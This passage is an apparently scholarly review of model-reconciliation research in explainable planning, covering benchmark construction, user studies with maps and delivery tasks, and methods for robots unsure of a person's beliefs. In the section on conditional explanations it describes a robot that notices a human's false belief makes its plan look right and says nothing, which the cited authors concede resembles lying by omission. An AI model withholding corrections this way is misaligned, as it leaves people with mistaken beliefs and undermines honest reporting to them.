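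1. The lengths are whole numbers, and with a mean of 1 over five cases they add up to 5.
2. The standard deviation of a sample is the square root of the summed squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of cases. The squared distances therefore add up to 4 × 0.71², or about 2. (Dividing by five instead would give a sum of 2.5, which is impossible with whole numbers.)
3. The only way to get 2 is for one length to be one above the mean and another to be one below it.

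The five lengths must be 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so in one case the robot's plan was already optimal in M_H. Similar calculations show that there were two such cases in the first Rover problem, one in the fifth, and one in the fifth Driverlog problem, so at least 5 of the 100 pairs needed no explanation. In these cases, blind search succeeds on the first model it tests. They lower the average length and time without testing a method's ability to find an explanation.

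The Rover results also reverse the ranking from 2021. In the paper that introduced it, the logic-based algorithm was never slower than the 2017 search in Rover, and it was much faster when M_H lacked many items. In 2026, it took longer than blind search on three Rover problems and failed on the other two. The problems, programs and computers differ, so the recipe may not be the only cause. But the change is consistent with the 2022 article, because the explanations were shorter and some plans were long, with up to 22 steps.

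### Comparing algorithms

A good reply to complaints about unrealistic test problems is that the tests are meant to compare algorithms, not to describe people. Every method receives the same pairs of models, so a strange M_H is equally strange for all of them. Sreedharan and Bercher say they want to identify new translations of the problem, not to build the fastest solver. In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on problems and ran separate studies with users.

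The reply works for a claim such as "this algorithm was faster on these problems". It works less well for a general ranking, which depends on how long the explanations are and whether they concern validity or optimality, and the recipe influences both. A designer choosing an algorithm for real users needs to know which kinds of mistake those users make. Tests that vary one property at a time, like the one on explanation and plan length by Vasileiou and colleagues, help the designer more than averages over random deletions, because the designer can look up the conditions that resemble their own.

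The reply also doesn't cover the 20% figure from 2017. Chakraborti and colleagues use it to argue that minimal explanations spare people a lot of unnecessary information. That is a claim about people, and how much information an MCE spares them depends on how many irrelevant errors they really have.

One result about difficulty does not depend on any recipe. In their 2022 paper on complexity, Sreedharan and colleagues first note that asking whether an explanation exists is trivial. The answer is always yes, because the robot can give the whole model difference. They then ask whether there is an explanation with exactly k corrections, which amounts to the following statement:

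there is a set of k corrections such that the robot's plan is valid in the corrected model and, for every shorter sequence of actions, that sequence is not a valid plan there

Sreedharan and colleagues proved this problem complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which means that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. To show that it belongs to the class, they translate the statement into a logical formula with three groups of variables, which represent the corrections, the robot's plan and the possible shorter plans. Vasileiou and colleagues had already placed a similar question about their logical version of the task in the same class in 2021.

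The proof concerns the worst case over all possible pairs of models, so no choice of test problems can make it false, and it can't be used to estimate how long a typical case takes. Unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no algorithm will solve every case quickly. Sreedharan and Bercher show that the problem is just as hard in the worst case when the two models differ only in their initial states and actions can have conditional effects. Their test problems were of this kind, and blind search solved them in under a minute on average.

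## What do user studies show when participants are given the model?

Benchmark tests use a generated M_H in place of a person. In a user study, participants have to believe what M_H contains, or the explanations the robot computes from it may not suit them. Researchers usually teach participants the model, for example by giving them an out-of-date map or describing a delivery task with one rule altered, and the robot then corrects the error. Zakershahrak and colleagues did this by not telling participants about a rover's limited storage and its camera.

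### Explaining a route to a teammate

In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published two studies based on the search-and-rescue example. The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues reports them again. Both studies used the same 12 maps of a building in which rubble blocked some passages. The robot and its commander had different maps of the rubble, so M_R and M_H differed only in the initial state. The researchers chose this task partly because people without training can easily picture it. They thought experts should ideally evaluate tasks such as logistics.

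In the first study, students played the robot. Each student saw the true map, with a route marked on it, next to a teammate's map. They had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve participants received only this instruction, and ten others were also told to use as little information as possible. The researchers removed the data from five more who misinterpreted the instructions.

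Chakraborti and colleagues then compared each explanation with the types from their 2017 paper. Participants who could write as much as they liked mostly gave model patches, which list every difference between the maps. Those who had to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Both groups clearly preferred these two types to plan patches.

The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but they report that they were wrong. They suggest this was because the full list of differences was not very long and participants were under no time pressure. In an earlier version of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues report that minimal explanations in the second study, which used the same maps, averaged 2.5 items.

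The preference for complete explanations is less informative than it looks, because the instructions almost repeat the definitions. Every participant had to make the route optimal on the teammate's map, which makes an explanation complete, and the group of ten also had to keep the explanation as short as possible, which makes it an MCE. The results show that people can find such explanations by eye on a small map, but not that they would aim for them unprompted. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that they primed participants to mark changes on the map. They did so because the theory they were testing starts from model differences.

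In their comments, where participants had more freedom, most agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a route, but they were less confident that the changes were sufficient, and many added explanations in words. Some compared the route with a particular alternative, and some worked out the costs of the alternatives. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites the map studies as showing that users understood model reconciliation explanations and believed they were necessary. The finding about necessity comes from these 22 students, whose task was to explain routes by changing maps.

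The students also knew M_H, because their page showed the teammate's map. Someone explaining a route to a real colleague would first have to guess what the colleague believes.

### Judging a robot's route

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. They saw their own map, asked the robot for a plan, and judged whether its route was optimal or merely workable. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation or skip to the next map. Explanations appeared as changes to their map. For the robot's optimal route, the explanation was an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random. On some maps, the robot might instead propose a route that was optimal on the participant's map, or a compromise between the two routes.

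Chakraborti and colleagues analysed the answers of people who had asked for an explanation. After an MCE or a model patch, the correct answer was always "optimal", because both types of explanation are complete. A plan patch supported the same answer on seven of the maps. On the other five (four elsewhere in the paper), it showed only that the route worked, so participants should not have concluded that it was optimal. Participants overwhelmingly chose the correct answer, including on these five maps. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

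The overall result is a weak test of understanding because "optimal" was usually the correct answer. If each type of explanation came up equally often on each map, "optimal" was wrong in 1/3 × 5/12 of the cases, or about 14%. Someone who always answered "optimal" without reading the explanations would have been right about 86% of the time.

The five maps with plan patches are better evidence, since this habit would have failed there. But there were few such cases, about 45 at most. That assumes all 27 people asked for an explanation on all five maps, and about a third of those 135 explanations were plan patches.

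The scoring system also affected how often people asked. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one cost 20, a request for an explanation cost 5, and passing cost nothing. Suppose a participant expects to answer correctly with probability p without an explanation, and is sure to be right with one. Their expected scores are:

- without an explanation: 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20
- with an explanation: 50 − 5 = 45.

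Asking is worthwhile whenever p is below 65/70, or about 93%. Participants also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, which gave them another reason to ask, although none of the routes was impossible.

The cash bonus made asking even more attractive. The highest bonus required 540 points, exactly what a participant earned with 12 correct answers and 12 requests. One wrong answer ruled out this bonus, because the other 11 answers could bring the total to at most 530. Participants who wanted the highest bonus therefore lost nothing by asking every time.

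These incentives help explain why people asked about a third of the time when the route was already optimal on their own map. That figure also comes from few cases. The earlier version of the paper lists 40, but its counts total 447 cases, even though 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324. The published version omits the counts.

In about 40% of the cases where the route was not optimal on their map, participants did not ask. The incentives make this harder to explain, since they had little to lose by asking. According to the earlier version, participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so the average may describe few of them well.

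In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues explain that they focused on people who asked because those who didn't may have had a different model in mind from the one on the screen. The assumption behind the explanations would then not hold for them. This is a reasonable way to test the explanations, but in choosing it the researchers also concede that people who are given a map may not reason from it.

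### Correcting a delivery plan

Vasileiou and colleagues included a stricter check in their 2022 article. In their study, a truck has to deliver a package from city A to city E. The truck burns two gallons of fuel per mile, so it must refuel at city C on the way. Participants were told that it burns one gallon per mile, which makes the direct route look possible.

The study went as follows:

1. Participants took tutorials on planning and on the delivery task, and then made the shortest plan they could with the altered model. They could test the plan and see its errors before submitting it.
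2. The researchers removed people whose plans did not work in the altered model. They also removed people whose plans needed no explanation, for example because the truck refuelled anyway.
3. The remaining participants learned that their information had contained errors. The main group received an explanation in words and pictures and answered eight questions about it. The control group learned only which of their actions were wrong.
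4. Both groups corrected their plans, this time without being able to test them.

| | Main group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 50 | 50 |
| Removed | 15 (30%) | 13 (26%) |
| Remaining | 35 | 37 |
| Corrected their plan | 32 (91%) | 9 (24%) |

The main group answered an average of six of the eight questions correctly. Altogether, the researchers removed 28 of 100 people.

Vasileiou and colleagues consider whether this removal biased the results towards people who are good at planning. They reply that everyone could test their plans in the first task, and that the control group did much worse although a similar number of its members passed. The second reply is strong because the groups had received the same treatment up to that point, so the removal is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Even if all 15 people removed from the main group had failed to correct their plans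 and all 13 removed from the control group had succeeded, the main group would still have done better, with 32 of 50 (64%) against 22 of 50 (44%).

The explanation therefore helped more than a hint about which actions were wrong. The study is much less informative about the value of knowing M_H, because the two models differed only in fuel consumption. The minimal explanation was the full model difference, so the robot had nothing to select. Someone who did not know what participants believed could have made the same correction by stating the truck's true fuel consumption. The researchers wrote the text of the explanation by hand.

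### Pictures, text and kinds of correction

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) used a similar procedure to compare two ways of presenting an explanation. Half of the 200 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, used a visual display of the plan and the state of the world after each action, and the other half used text.

Participants had to deliver a package by truck and aeroplane. Within each group, half of them learned a false rule, that aeroplanes can fly between any two locations, when they can fly only between hubs. The other half learned the correct rules but had the wrong starting location for the package. Thirty people failed to make a valid plan with their altered model and one failed the attention checks, which left 169 participants.

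| | Visual display | Text | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 86 | 83 | |
| Corrected their plan | 60 (70%) | 52 (63%) | no |
| Average time to correct it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | no |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | yes |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that people understood explanations better with the visual display, but the statistical test for the one significant result lists 193 people, more than the 169 who remained. Everyone received an explanation, so the study cannot show how much either kind helped compared with none.

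The kind of error made little difference. Across both displays, 54 of 83 people (65%) corrected their plan after learning the real rule for aeroplanes, and 58 of 86 (67%) did so after learning where the package was. This fits the basic search, which counts all corrections equally.

People may still prefer some corrections to others. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared kinds of model difference that the theory treats as equivalent, and found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. When several explanations are equally short, the basic search does not favor the one people prefer. Neither error in the VizXP study concerned an effect, and the map studies contained only errors about the initial state, so none of these studies included the kind of correction people preferred.

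### The people removed from the results

In the map study with explainers, the researchers removed people who had misinterpreted the instructions. The two delivery studies went further and removed people who did not plan as the altered model required.

| Study | Recruited | Analysed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, participants explain | 27 | 22 | 5 (19%) |
| Maps, participants judge routes | 27 | 27, mainly when they asked for an explanation | none reported |
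| VizXP | 200 | 169 | 31 (16%) |
| Delivery by truck | 100 | 72 | 28 (28%) |

Participants in the delivery studies had tutorials, a written description of the model, a button to test their plans and a cash reward for success. Still, 28% of those in the truck study did not produce the kind of plan the researchers needed. Some may have believed everything in the altered model but struggled to make a plan or use the website, so the figure does not directly measure how many people held beliefs that differed from the model.

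Participants who refuelled without needing to had learned that the truck could make the trip directly, which was the optimal plan in M_H. They may have been careful about fuel, or they may not have looked for the shortest plan. Either way, M_H failed to predict their plan, and excluding them removed evidence against the assumption that people plan optimally. Vasileiou and colleagues do not report how many such participants there were.

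The filter may also have let through people who had not learned the model, since Kumar and colleagues suspect that a fair number of participants passed the first task by using the test button, without understanding the planning problem well. Submitting a valid plan is therefore only a rough sign that a person's beliefs match M_H. The later measures are also imperfect. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to correct their plans, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to typing errors.

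The 91% success rate applies only to people who had passed the filter. Of everyone recruited for the main group, 64% both passed it and went on to correct their plan. A robot working with the public can't filter people out, so it also has to explain its plan to careful people who would have refuelled anyway and to people who never understood the task.

### The case for teaching the model

Teaching all participants the same M_H first is ordinary experimental control. If participants had kept their own beliefs about trucks and fuel, an explanation might have failed because the robot had the wrong M_H, because the explanation was badly worded, or because the participant understood it but made a planning mistake. With a shared M_H, researchers can set aside the first possibility and study the other two.

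Excluding participants who have not learned the model follows the same logic. Model reconciliation guarantees that a plan will be optimal in the corrected M_H. If a participant's beliefs never matched M_H, their failure is not evidence against that guarantee. Vasileiou and colleagues give this reason, saying that they had to exclude people who did not understand their assigned model because the explanation depends on the human's model.

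Teaching participants the model also allows a fair comparison between groups. Everyone in the truck study began with the same false belief about fuel, so differences in prior knowledge are unlikely to explain why one group did much better than the other. If the study had used participants' own beliefs, it would have needed many more people and a different explanation for each set of beliefs.

The map studies are also easier to defend because, with a shared blueprint, giving a participant an outdated map is close to how a real commander would come to hold an outdated belief. The truck study has no such parallel. It gave participants a deliberately halved figure for fuel consumption, and drivers do not usually learn their fuel consumption that way.

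Chakraborti and colleagues state that their evaluations share the assumptions of the original research on model reconciliation. They argue that the studies remain valid for later methods that allow for uncertainty about M_H, because those methods do not change the output of model reconciliation. This is reasonable if the question is whether people understand a correction, since they don't see how the robot chose it. But a robot that is wrong about M_H may choose a different correction, and these studies do not test what happens then.

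### Taught errors and people's own beliefs

In these studies, the researchers wrote the false model, taught it to participants, and used it to compute or write the explanation, so none of the robots had to find out what anyone believed. The results therefore can't show that a robot would have identified a false belief held by someone it had just met.

The user studies also don't show whether people correct their own beliefs as readily as errors they learned a few minutes earlier. In the truck study, the false fuel consumption figure and its correction came from the same researchers. Participants had no other reason to believe the false figure, so they had little reason to resist the correction. A driver who has owned a similar truck for years has their own evidence and might conclude that the robot is wrong.

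Participants in the map study also knew from the start that the robot's map might differ from theirs, and those in the delivery studies learned that their information contained errors before they saw what the errors were. Outside an experiment, people often don't suspect that they are mistaken, so the robot would also have to persuade them that they are.

Even people who accept a correction may change more of their beliefs than the robot intends, while the basic search leaves the rest of M_H unchanged. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three user studies in which people consistently preferred to revise their beliefs in line with an explanation. Classical theories of belief change, which aim to keep as many old beliefs as possible, do not necessarily capture these results. A commander who learns that one passage is open might stop trusting the whole map, and the corrected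 M_H would no longer describe what they believe. The map game was unlikely to reveal this, because participants got a new map for each problem.

To test whether knowing M_H helps, researchers could ask participants what they believe about a real task before the robot explains anything. Some participants would then receive an explanation based on their own answers, and others one based on a single model the designer wrote for everybody. The Greek-letter study by Vasileiou and Yeoh made a similar comparison, but with terms the researchers had taught.

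No published study of model reconciliation appears to measure the models participants bring with them, although relevant experiments may exist under other names. The closest precedent is in explicable planning, where Kulkarni and colleagues based M_H on a questionnaire but wrote a single model for everyone.

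## Do later methods do without a designer's model of the person?

In the benchmarks and user studies so far, the robot had a single, complete M_H. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods for robots that are unsure what a person believes, and in 2026 two groups presented systems with no explicit M_H. Most of these methods still need some information about the person, such as a list of beliefs they might hold or the words they know. How researchers produce this information for their tests affects what the tests can show.

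### Listing what the person might believe

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) replaces the single M_H with an annotated model, a planning model in which some preconditions, effects, initial facts and goal facts are certain and others are only possible. Each action still has one known cost. Each possible item is either in the person's model or not, so an annotated model with k possible items stands for 2^k ordinary models. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that one of these is the person's actual model.

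Each possible item has a probability p, the robot's confidence that the person believes it. To get the probability of a whole model, the robot multiplies together p for every item in the model and 1 − p for every item missing from it. This treats the beliefs as independent, although someone who knows one fact about a robot's posture is probably more likely to know another.

Suppose the Fetch robot is sure that a person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the person knows moving requires a lowered torso, and a 20% chance that they know tucking the arm lowers the torso. The table shows how the robot's four-step plan looks to them after each of two explanations.

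| What the person already knows | Probability | After "move needs a tucked arm" | After "move needs a tucked arm" and "tuck lowers the torso" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither fact | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | optimal | optimal |
| move needs a lowered torso | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | not valid | optimal |
| tuck lowers the torso | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | optimal | optimal |
| both facts | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | optimal | optimal |

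The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it makes the plan optimal. The one-item explanation has a robustness of 0.56 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.76. The two-item explanation has a robustness of 1, so it is conformant, which means it works in every possible model, however unlikely. The exact probabilities therefore matter only to a designer who is willing to accept a robustness below 1.

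The two-item explanation is also a minimally monotonic explanation (MME) for Fetch. If the robot is unsure about every item in the model difference and nothing else, the shortest conformant explanations are exactly the MMEs, because both must work whichever of these items the person already knows. The robot can therefore explain its plan with two corrections without knowing which of the three Fetch items the person already knows.

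But the method still needs the designer to list the right beliefs. Neither correction will satisfy someone who believes that Fetch can throw the block. If the designer adds this belief to the list, a conformant explanation has to include a correction for it for everyone, even people who never thought of throwing.

### Checking two models instead of all of them

Testing a plan for optimality in all 2^k models would take a long time. Sreedharan and colleagues test only two:

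- the most permissive model has all the possible add effects and initial facts, and none of the possible preconditions, delete effects or goal facts
- the least permissive model has all the possible preconditions, delete effects and goal facts, and none of the possible add effects or initial facts.

Any plan that is valid in one of the 2^k models is also valid in the most permissive one, for the same reason that deleting preconditions can only add plans. If the robot's plan is optimal in the most permissive model, none of the models contains a lower-cost plan. If it is also valid in the least permissive model, it is valid in all of them and therefore optimal in all of them. The argument requires that costs are known and that no action or goal requires a fact to be false.

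In the Fetch example, tucking lowers the torso in the most permissive model, and moving does not require a lowered torso. In the least permissive model, tucking does not lower the torso, and moving requires it to be lowered. After the correction "move needs a tucked arm", the robot's plan is optimal in the most permissive model but invalid in the least permissive one, because nothing in the plan lowers the torso there. Adding "tuck lowers the torso" makes the plan valid in that model too.

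The conformant search works like the one for a minimally complete explanation (MCE), except that it applies each correction to both models. Sreedharan and colleagues compared it with finding a separate MCE for each possible model. Both methods took about 11 seconds with two models, but with 16, the conformant search took 292 seconds and the separate searches took 936. Each separate search also returns an explanation that may not work in the other models.

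### The commander's sixteen possible models

The robot in the search-and-rescue example is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, which gives 16 possible models. Two of the beliefs are about whether the path from the robot's starting point, P1, to P9 is open and whether the path from P4 to P5, where it has to collect data, is open. The other two are about whether the robot can use its hands and whether it needs them to clear rubble. In the most permissive model, both paths are open and the robot has working hands but can clear rubble without them. In the least permissive model, both paths are blocked and the robot needs its hands to clear rubble but cannot use them.

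The conformant explanation has three corrections:

1. The robot cannot use its hands.
2. Clearing a passage requires hands.
3. The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

The three corrections settle three of the four beliefs, leaving two of the 16 models, which differ only on the path from P4 to P5. The explanation is conformant only if the robot's route does not depend on that path. The corrections seem designed to rule out a route through P9, which the commander might otherwise expect because they think the path is open or that the robot could clear it.

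The published example has two inconsistencies. According to the text, the commander wrongly believes that the path to P9 is blocked, but the explanation they receive is that it is blocked. The text also lists the robot's hands among the uncertain items, while the explanation labels them as a known difference.

In this example, the commander already knew that clearing a passage requires hands, so the second correction was redundant. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that redundant corrections could annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

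### Asking before explaining

A conditional explanation avoids some of this redundancy by letting the robot ask questions. It is a plan for a conversation in which each step is a question or a correction, and later steps depend on the person's answers.

The Fetch robot could first ask whether the person knows that moving requires a lowered torso. If they don't, the robot tells them that moving requires a tucked arm. If they do, it tells them that tucking lowers the torso. Either way, the robot needs only one question and one correction. The correction is redundant only for the 6% of people who already know both facts about the torso, whereas the second correction in the conformant explanation is redundant for 20%.

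To decide whether a question is worthwhile, the robot has to weigh the conversations that could follow each answer. Sreedharan and colleagues calculate the cost of asking as

1 + cost of the shorter conversation + γ × cost of the longer one

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer would show that nothing needs explaining, while the other would leave three corrections to make. With γ = 1, asking costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the robot would rather make the three corrections without asking. With γ = 0.4, the value they used in their tests, asking costs 1 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.2, and the robot takes the chance.

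In such a conversation, the robot may discover that an error in the person's beliefs makes its plan look right, and say nothing about the error. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this as lying by omission, but they point out that people also select what to explain.

They also describe a faster "anytime" method, in which the robot makes assumptions about the uncertain beliefs, finds an explanation that works under those assumptions, and asks the person whether they are right. If they aren't, the robot uses the answers to continue the search. The first explanation it finds is not necessarily the shortest.

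### Results with simulated people

For the tests in their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues used ten problems from each of three domains. They made the person's true model by removing five random items from each problem. They then moved three random items from the true model to the list of possible items, which gave the robot eight possible models to consider. When the robot asked a question, a program looked up the answer in the true model.

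The table shows averages over the ten problems, calculated from the published figures, and the range of run times in seconds.

| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant: corrections | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Conformant: redundant corrections among these | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Conditional: questions | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Conditional: corrections | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Anytime: questions | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
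| Anytime: corrections | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Conformant: run time | 2–343 | 55–1,748 | 4–183 |
| Conditional: run time | 9–539 | 73–1,783 | 9–835 |
| Anytime: run time | 7–29 | 18–29 | 5–26 |

Nearly half of the corrections in the conformant explanations were redundant. Conditional explanations had fewer corrections on 17 of the 30 problems and the same number on the rest. But if a question takes the person as long as a correction, the conditional conversations were longer on 19 problems and shorter on 4.

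The way Sreedharan and colleagues made the uncertain models limits what these results show. If they moved the three items as they describe, the person held all three beliefs, and all three agreed with M_R. A robot that assumed the person knew them would have had the correct M_H without asking anything. The tests therefore measure the downside of a robot's caution about things people already know, but they don't include a person who lacks one of the uncertain beliefs, whom the caution would help.

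The tests also start with a list of possible models that is sure to include the person's actual one. Sreedharan and colleagues expect a robot to learn such a list by observing people, but they concede in the 2018 paper that it is unrealistic to assume the robot will have a large collection of people's plans to learn from.

### Several people at once

An annotated model can also represent a group. It marks items that everyone believes as certain and items that only some people believe as possible. In one example, the robot has to explain its route to both the commander and a colleague inside the building. Both are wrong about two paths, and the colleague also thinks the path from P4 to P5 is blocked. The robot gives them a single explanation with three corrections, one of which only the colleague needs.

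The designer must know each person's model to build this annotated model, so the method makes the known-model assumption for every member of the group. The combined model also includes mixtures of beliefs that nobody holds. For example, "clear" and "collapsed" are separate facts about the path from P4 to P5, and both become possible, so the path is both clear and collapsed in the most permissive model. An explanation that has to work in such models may be longer than the group needs.

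### Simplified versions of the robot's model

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati instead assumed in 2018 that the person has a simplified version of M_R. As Vasileiou and Yeoh describe it, the robot makes simplified models by removing sets of facts from M_R and arranges them in a lattice, ordered by how much each one leaves out. The person names one or more plans they would have expected, and the robot looks for the models in the lattice that fit these plans.

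For Fetch, removing the fact that the arm is tucked, the fact that the torso is lowered, both or neither gives four models. If the person asks why the robot doesn't just pick up the block, move and put it down, only the model missing both facts fits, because this plan fails in the other three. If the person suggests crouching before the move, the model missing both facts and the model missing only the arm fact both fit. The robot doesn't have to find out which is right, because restoring the arm fact rules out the suggested plan in either model.

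With this method, the designer doesn't have to guess what a particular person believes, only which facts people might be missing. However, removing a fact removes it from every action, so the lattice doesn't include the original M_H for Fetch, in which the person knows that "tuck" tucks the arm but not that moving requires a tucked arm. The lattice also can't represent people who believe in rules that aren't in M_R. Removing facts from M_R never invalidates the robot's plan, so the lattice can't represent someone who thinks the plan is impossible.

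### Using words the person knows

Vasileiou and Yeoh's method starts from a list of words the person knows and whatever part of M_H is certain, which may be nothing. The user also sets a limit on the length of the explanation.

The robot first computes an ordinary explanation and then removes unfamiliar words by combining the statements that contain them. Vasileiou and Yeoh illustrate this with abstract letters, but one can put the same example into words. Suppose the robot wants to explain why it can drive, and its explanation has four statements:

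- the path is clear
- the arm is tucked
- if the arm is tucked, the torso is lowered
- if the path is clear and the torso is lowered, the robot can drive.

If "torso" is not on the user's list, the robot merges the last two statements into "if the path is clear and the arm is tucked, the robot can drive". The explanation now has three statements and still supports the same conclusion.

For their computer tests, Vasileiou and Yeoh made M_H from M_R by deleting between 20% and 80% of the actions, and the same share of each remaining action's preconditions and effects. The simulated user's vocabulary consisted of the words left in M_H after these deletions, plus further words from M_R if there were too few.

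In these tests, the length limit had much more effect than the minimum vocabulary. On the first Blocksworld problem, the ordinary explanation had 54 statements. With limits of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of that length, the personalised explanation had 32, 38, 43 and 49 statements, almost exactly what each limit allowed. When the minimum vocabulary instead rose from 20% to 80% of the robot's words, the explanation had 43 statements every time, and the robot removed 11 or 12 words. The robot stops removing words once the explanation is short enough, so the explanation can still contain words the user does not know.

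### Giving beliefs a weight

In an annotated model, the person either holds a belief or doesn't. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, instead represent M_H as a set of statements with weights. A higher weight means more certainty. The probability of a possible situation is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the statements that are true in it)

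An explanation now only has to make the conclusion more probable, not certain. If the explanation contradicts something the person believes, the robot also has to say which belief is wrong, and rejecting that belief has to make the explanation more probable.

One of their examples, put into words, involves a commander who is fairly sure that a storm hit a building and that, if it did, a certain passage is blocked. The commander has no opinion on whether the robot can get through, so they give it a probability of 0.5. The robot explains that the passage is open and that it can get through if the passage is open. If the commander accepted this, they would be certain that the robot can get through, but the explanation conflicts with what they believe, so its probability in their model is only about 0.1. The robot therefore adds that the commander is wrong about the storm blocking the passage.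 If they accept that, the probability of the explanation rises to 0.5.

Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the robot has the weighted statements from the start and leave how to acquire them to future work. The designer therefore now has to supply a weight for each statement as well as the statement itself. Vasileiou and colleagues give two reasons for using probabilities: the robot may be wrong about the person, and people hold beliefs with varying certainty. But a weight doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it represents. A robot that is unsure whether the commander believes something could ask, while a commander who is unsure whether it is true might need evidence.

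Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) also mention research in which a robot has no explicit M_H and instead learns which explanations people want by interacting with them.

### Letting the user ask

The assistive robot that Besch and colleagues built has no M_H. The user's question takes its place. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the green cup?" reveals that they believe there is a green cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it. A large language model picks out the action and the object and compares them with the robot's own models in four steps:

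1. Does the robot know this kind of object? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Is the action available right now? If so, the robot says that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, it says so.
4. Is the action blocked by an unmet precondition? If so, the robot names the precondition. Otherwise, it says that it has not been trained to do this.

If the user insists that a missing object is there, the robot can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

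Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes and ran each one three times. Each episode had an image, the robot's model of the scene and a user's question. They wrote the correct answers in advance. One of the researchers and a language model then judged the robot's answers, and the reported accuracy averages their judgements. The language model was the same one that had produced the answers, but its judgements agreed closely with the researcher's.

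| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 11 | 79% |
| Suggesting how to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

The same language model did considerably worse with only the image and general information about the robot, so access to the robot's models helped. Many of the errors about preconditions came from unusual names. For example, the robot's name for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. With a dictionary of such names, accuracy rose from 79% to 92%. The designer no longer has to describe the user's beliefs, but has to give everything in the robot's models a name that a language model can interpret.

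Because the robot waits for a question, it also cannot foresee confusion or choose a plan that avoids it. The system answers questions about why an action is not possible, so it could not tell a Fetch user why tucking the arm is worth an extra step. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of plan optimality to future work. They have not yet run a user study, which would show whether people ask questions that reveal what they have misunderstood.

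### Reconciling records instead of beliefs

In some situations, nobody can ask the person anything. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) study tasks that one worker leaves unfinished and another takes over. When the departing worker writes a report, the next worker may not be known, and their prior knowledge is unknown. Bishop and colleagues argue that any M_H would be a guess that nobody could check, so they reconcile the departing worker's report with an automatic log of events.

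The system turns both accounts into lists of facts and records where each fact came from. It marks which facts the accounts agree on, which appear in only one account, and which conflict. It also removes outdated facts, such as "Lily needs medication" once the log shows that she has received it. A language model then writes a report from the remaining facts.

To test the system, Bishop and colleagues had participants play a game in which they fetched items and messages for five patients. Nobody could finish in the time available, and participants wrote a report for the next player. This gave 13 unfinished tasks, each with a log and a participant's report. Reports that combined these two sources preserved more useful information than either source alone. They were about as useful as reports that a language model wrote directly from the same material, but contained much less misinformation.

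Because the true state of the game is known, Bishop and colleagues could check every claim in a report. But they lose the ability to adapt the report to its reader. An experienced successor and a newcomer would get the same report, and neither would learn which of their own beliefs about the task are wrong.

The scoring also still depends on some assumptions about the reader. It values a fact by the effort a hypothetical successor would need to rediscover it, but someone who already knew where a patient was would save no effort by reading that fact. No second player took over any of the 13 tasks, so the usefulness of the reports is an estimate.
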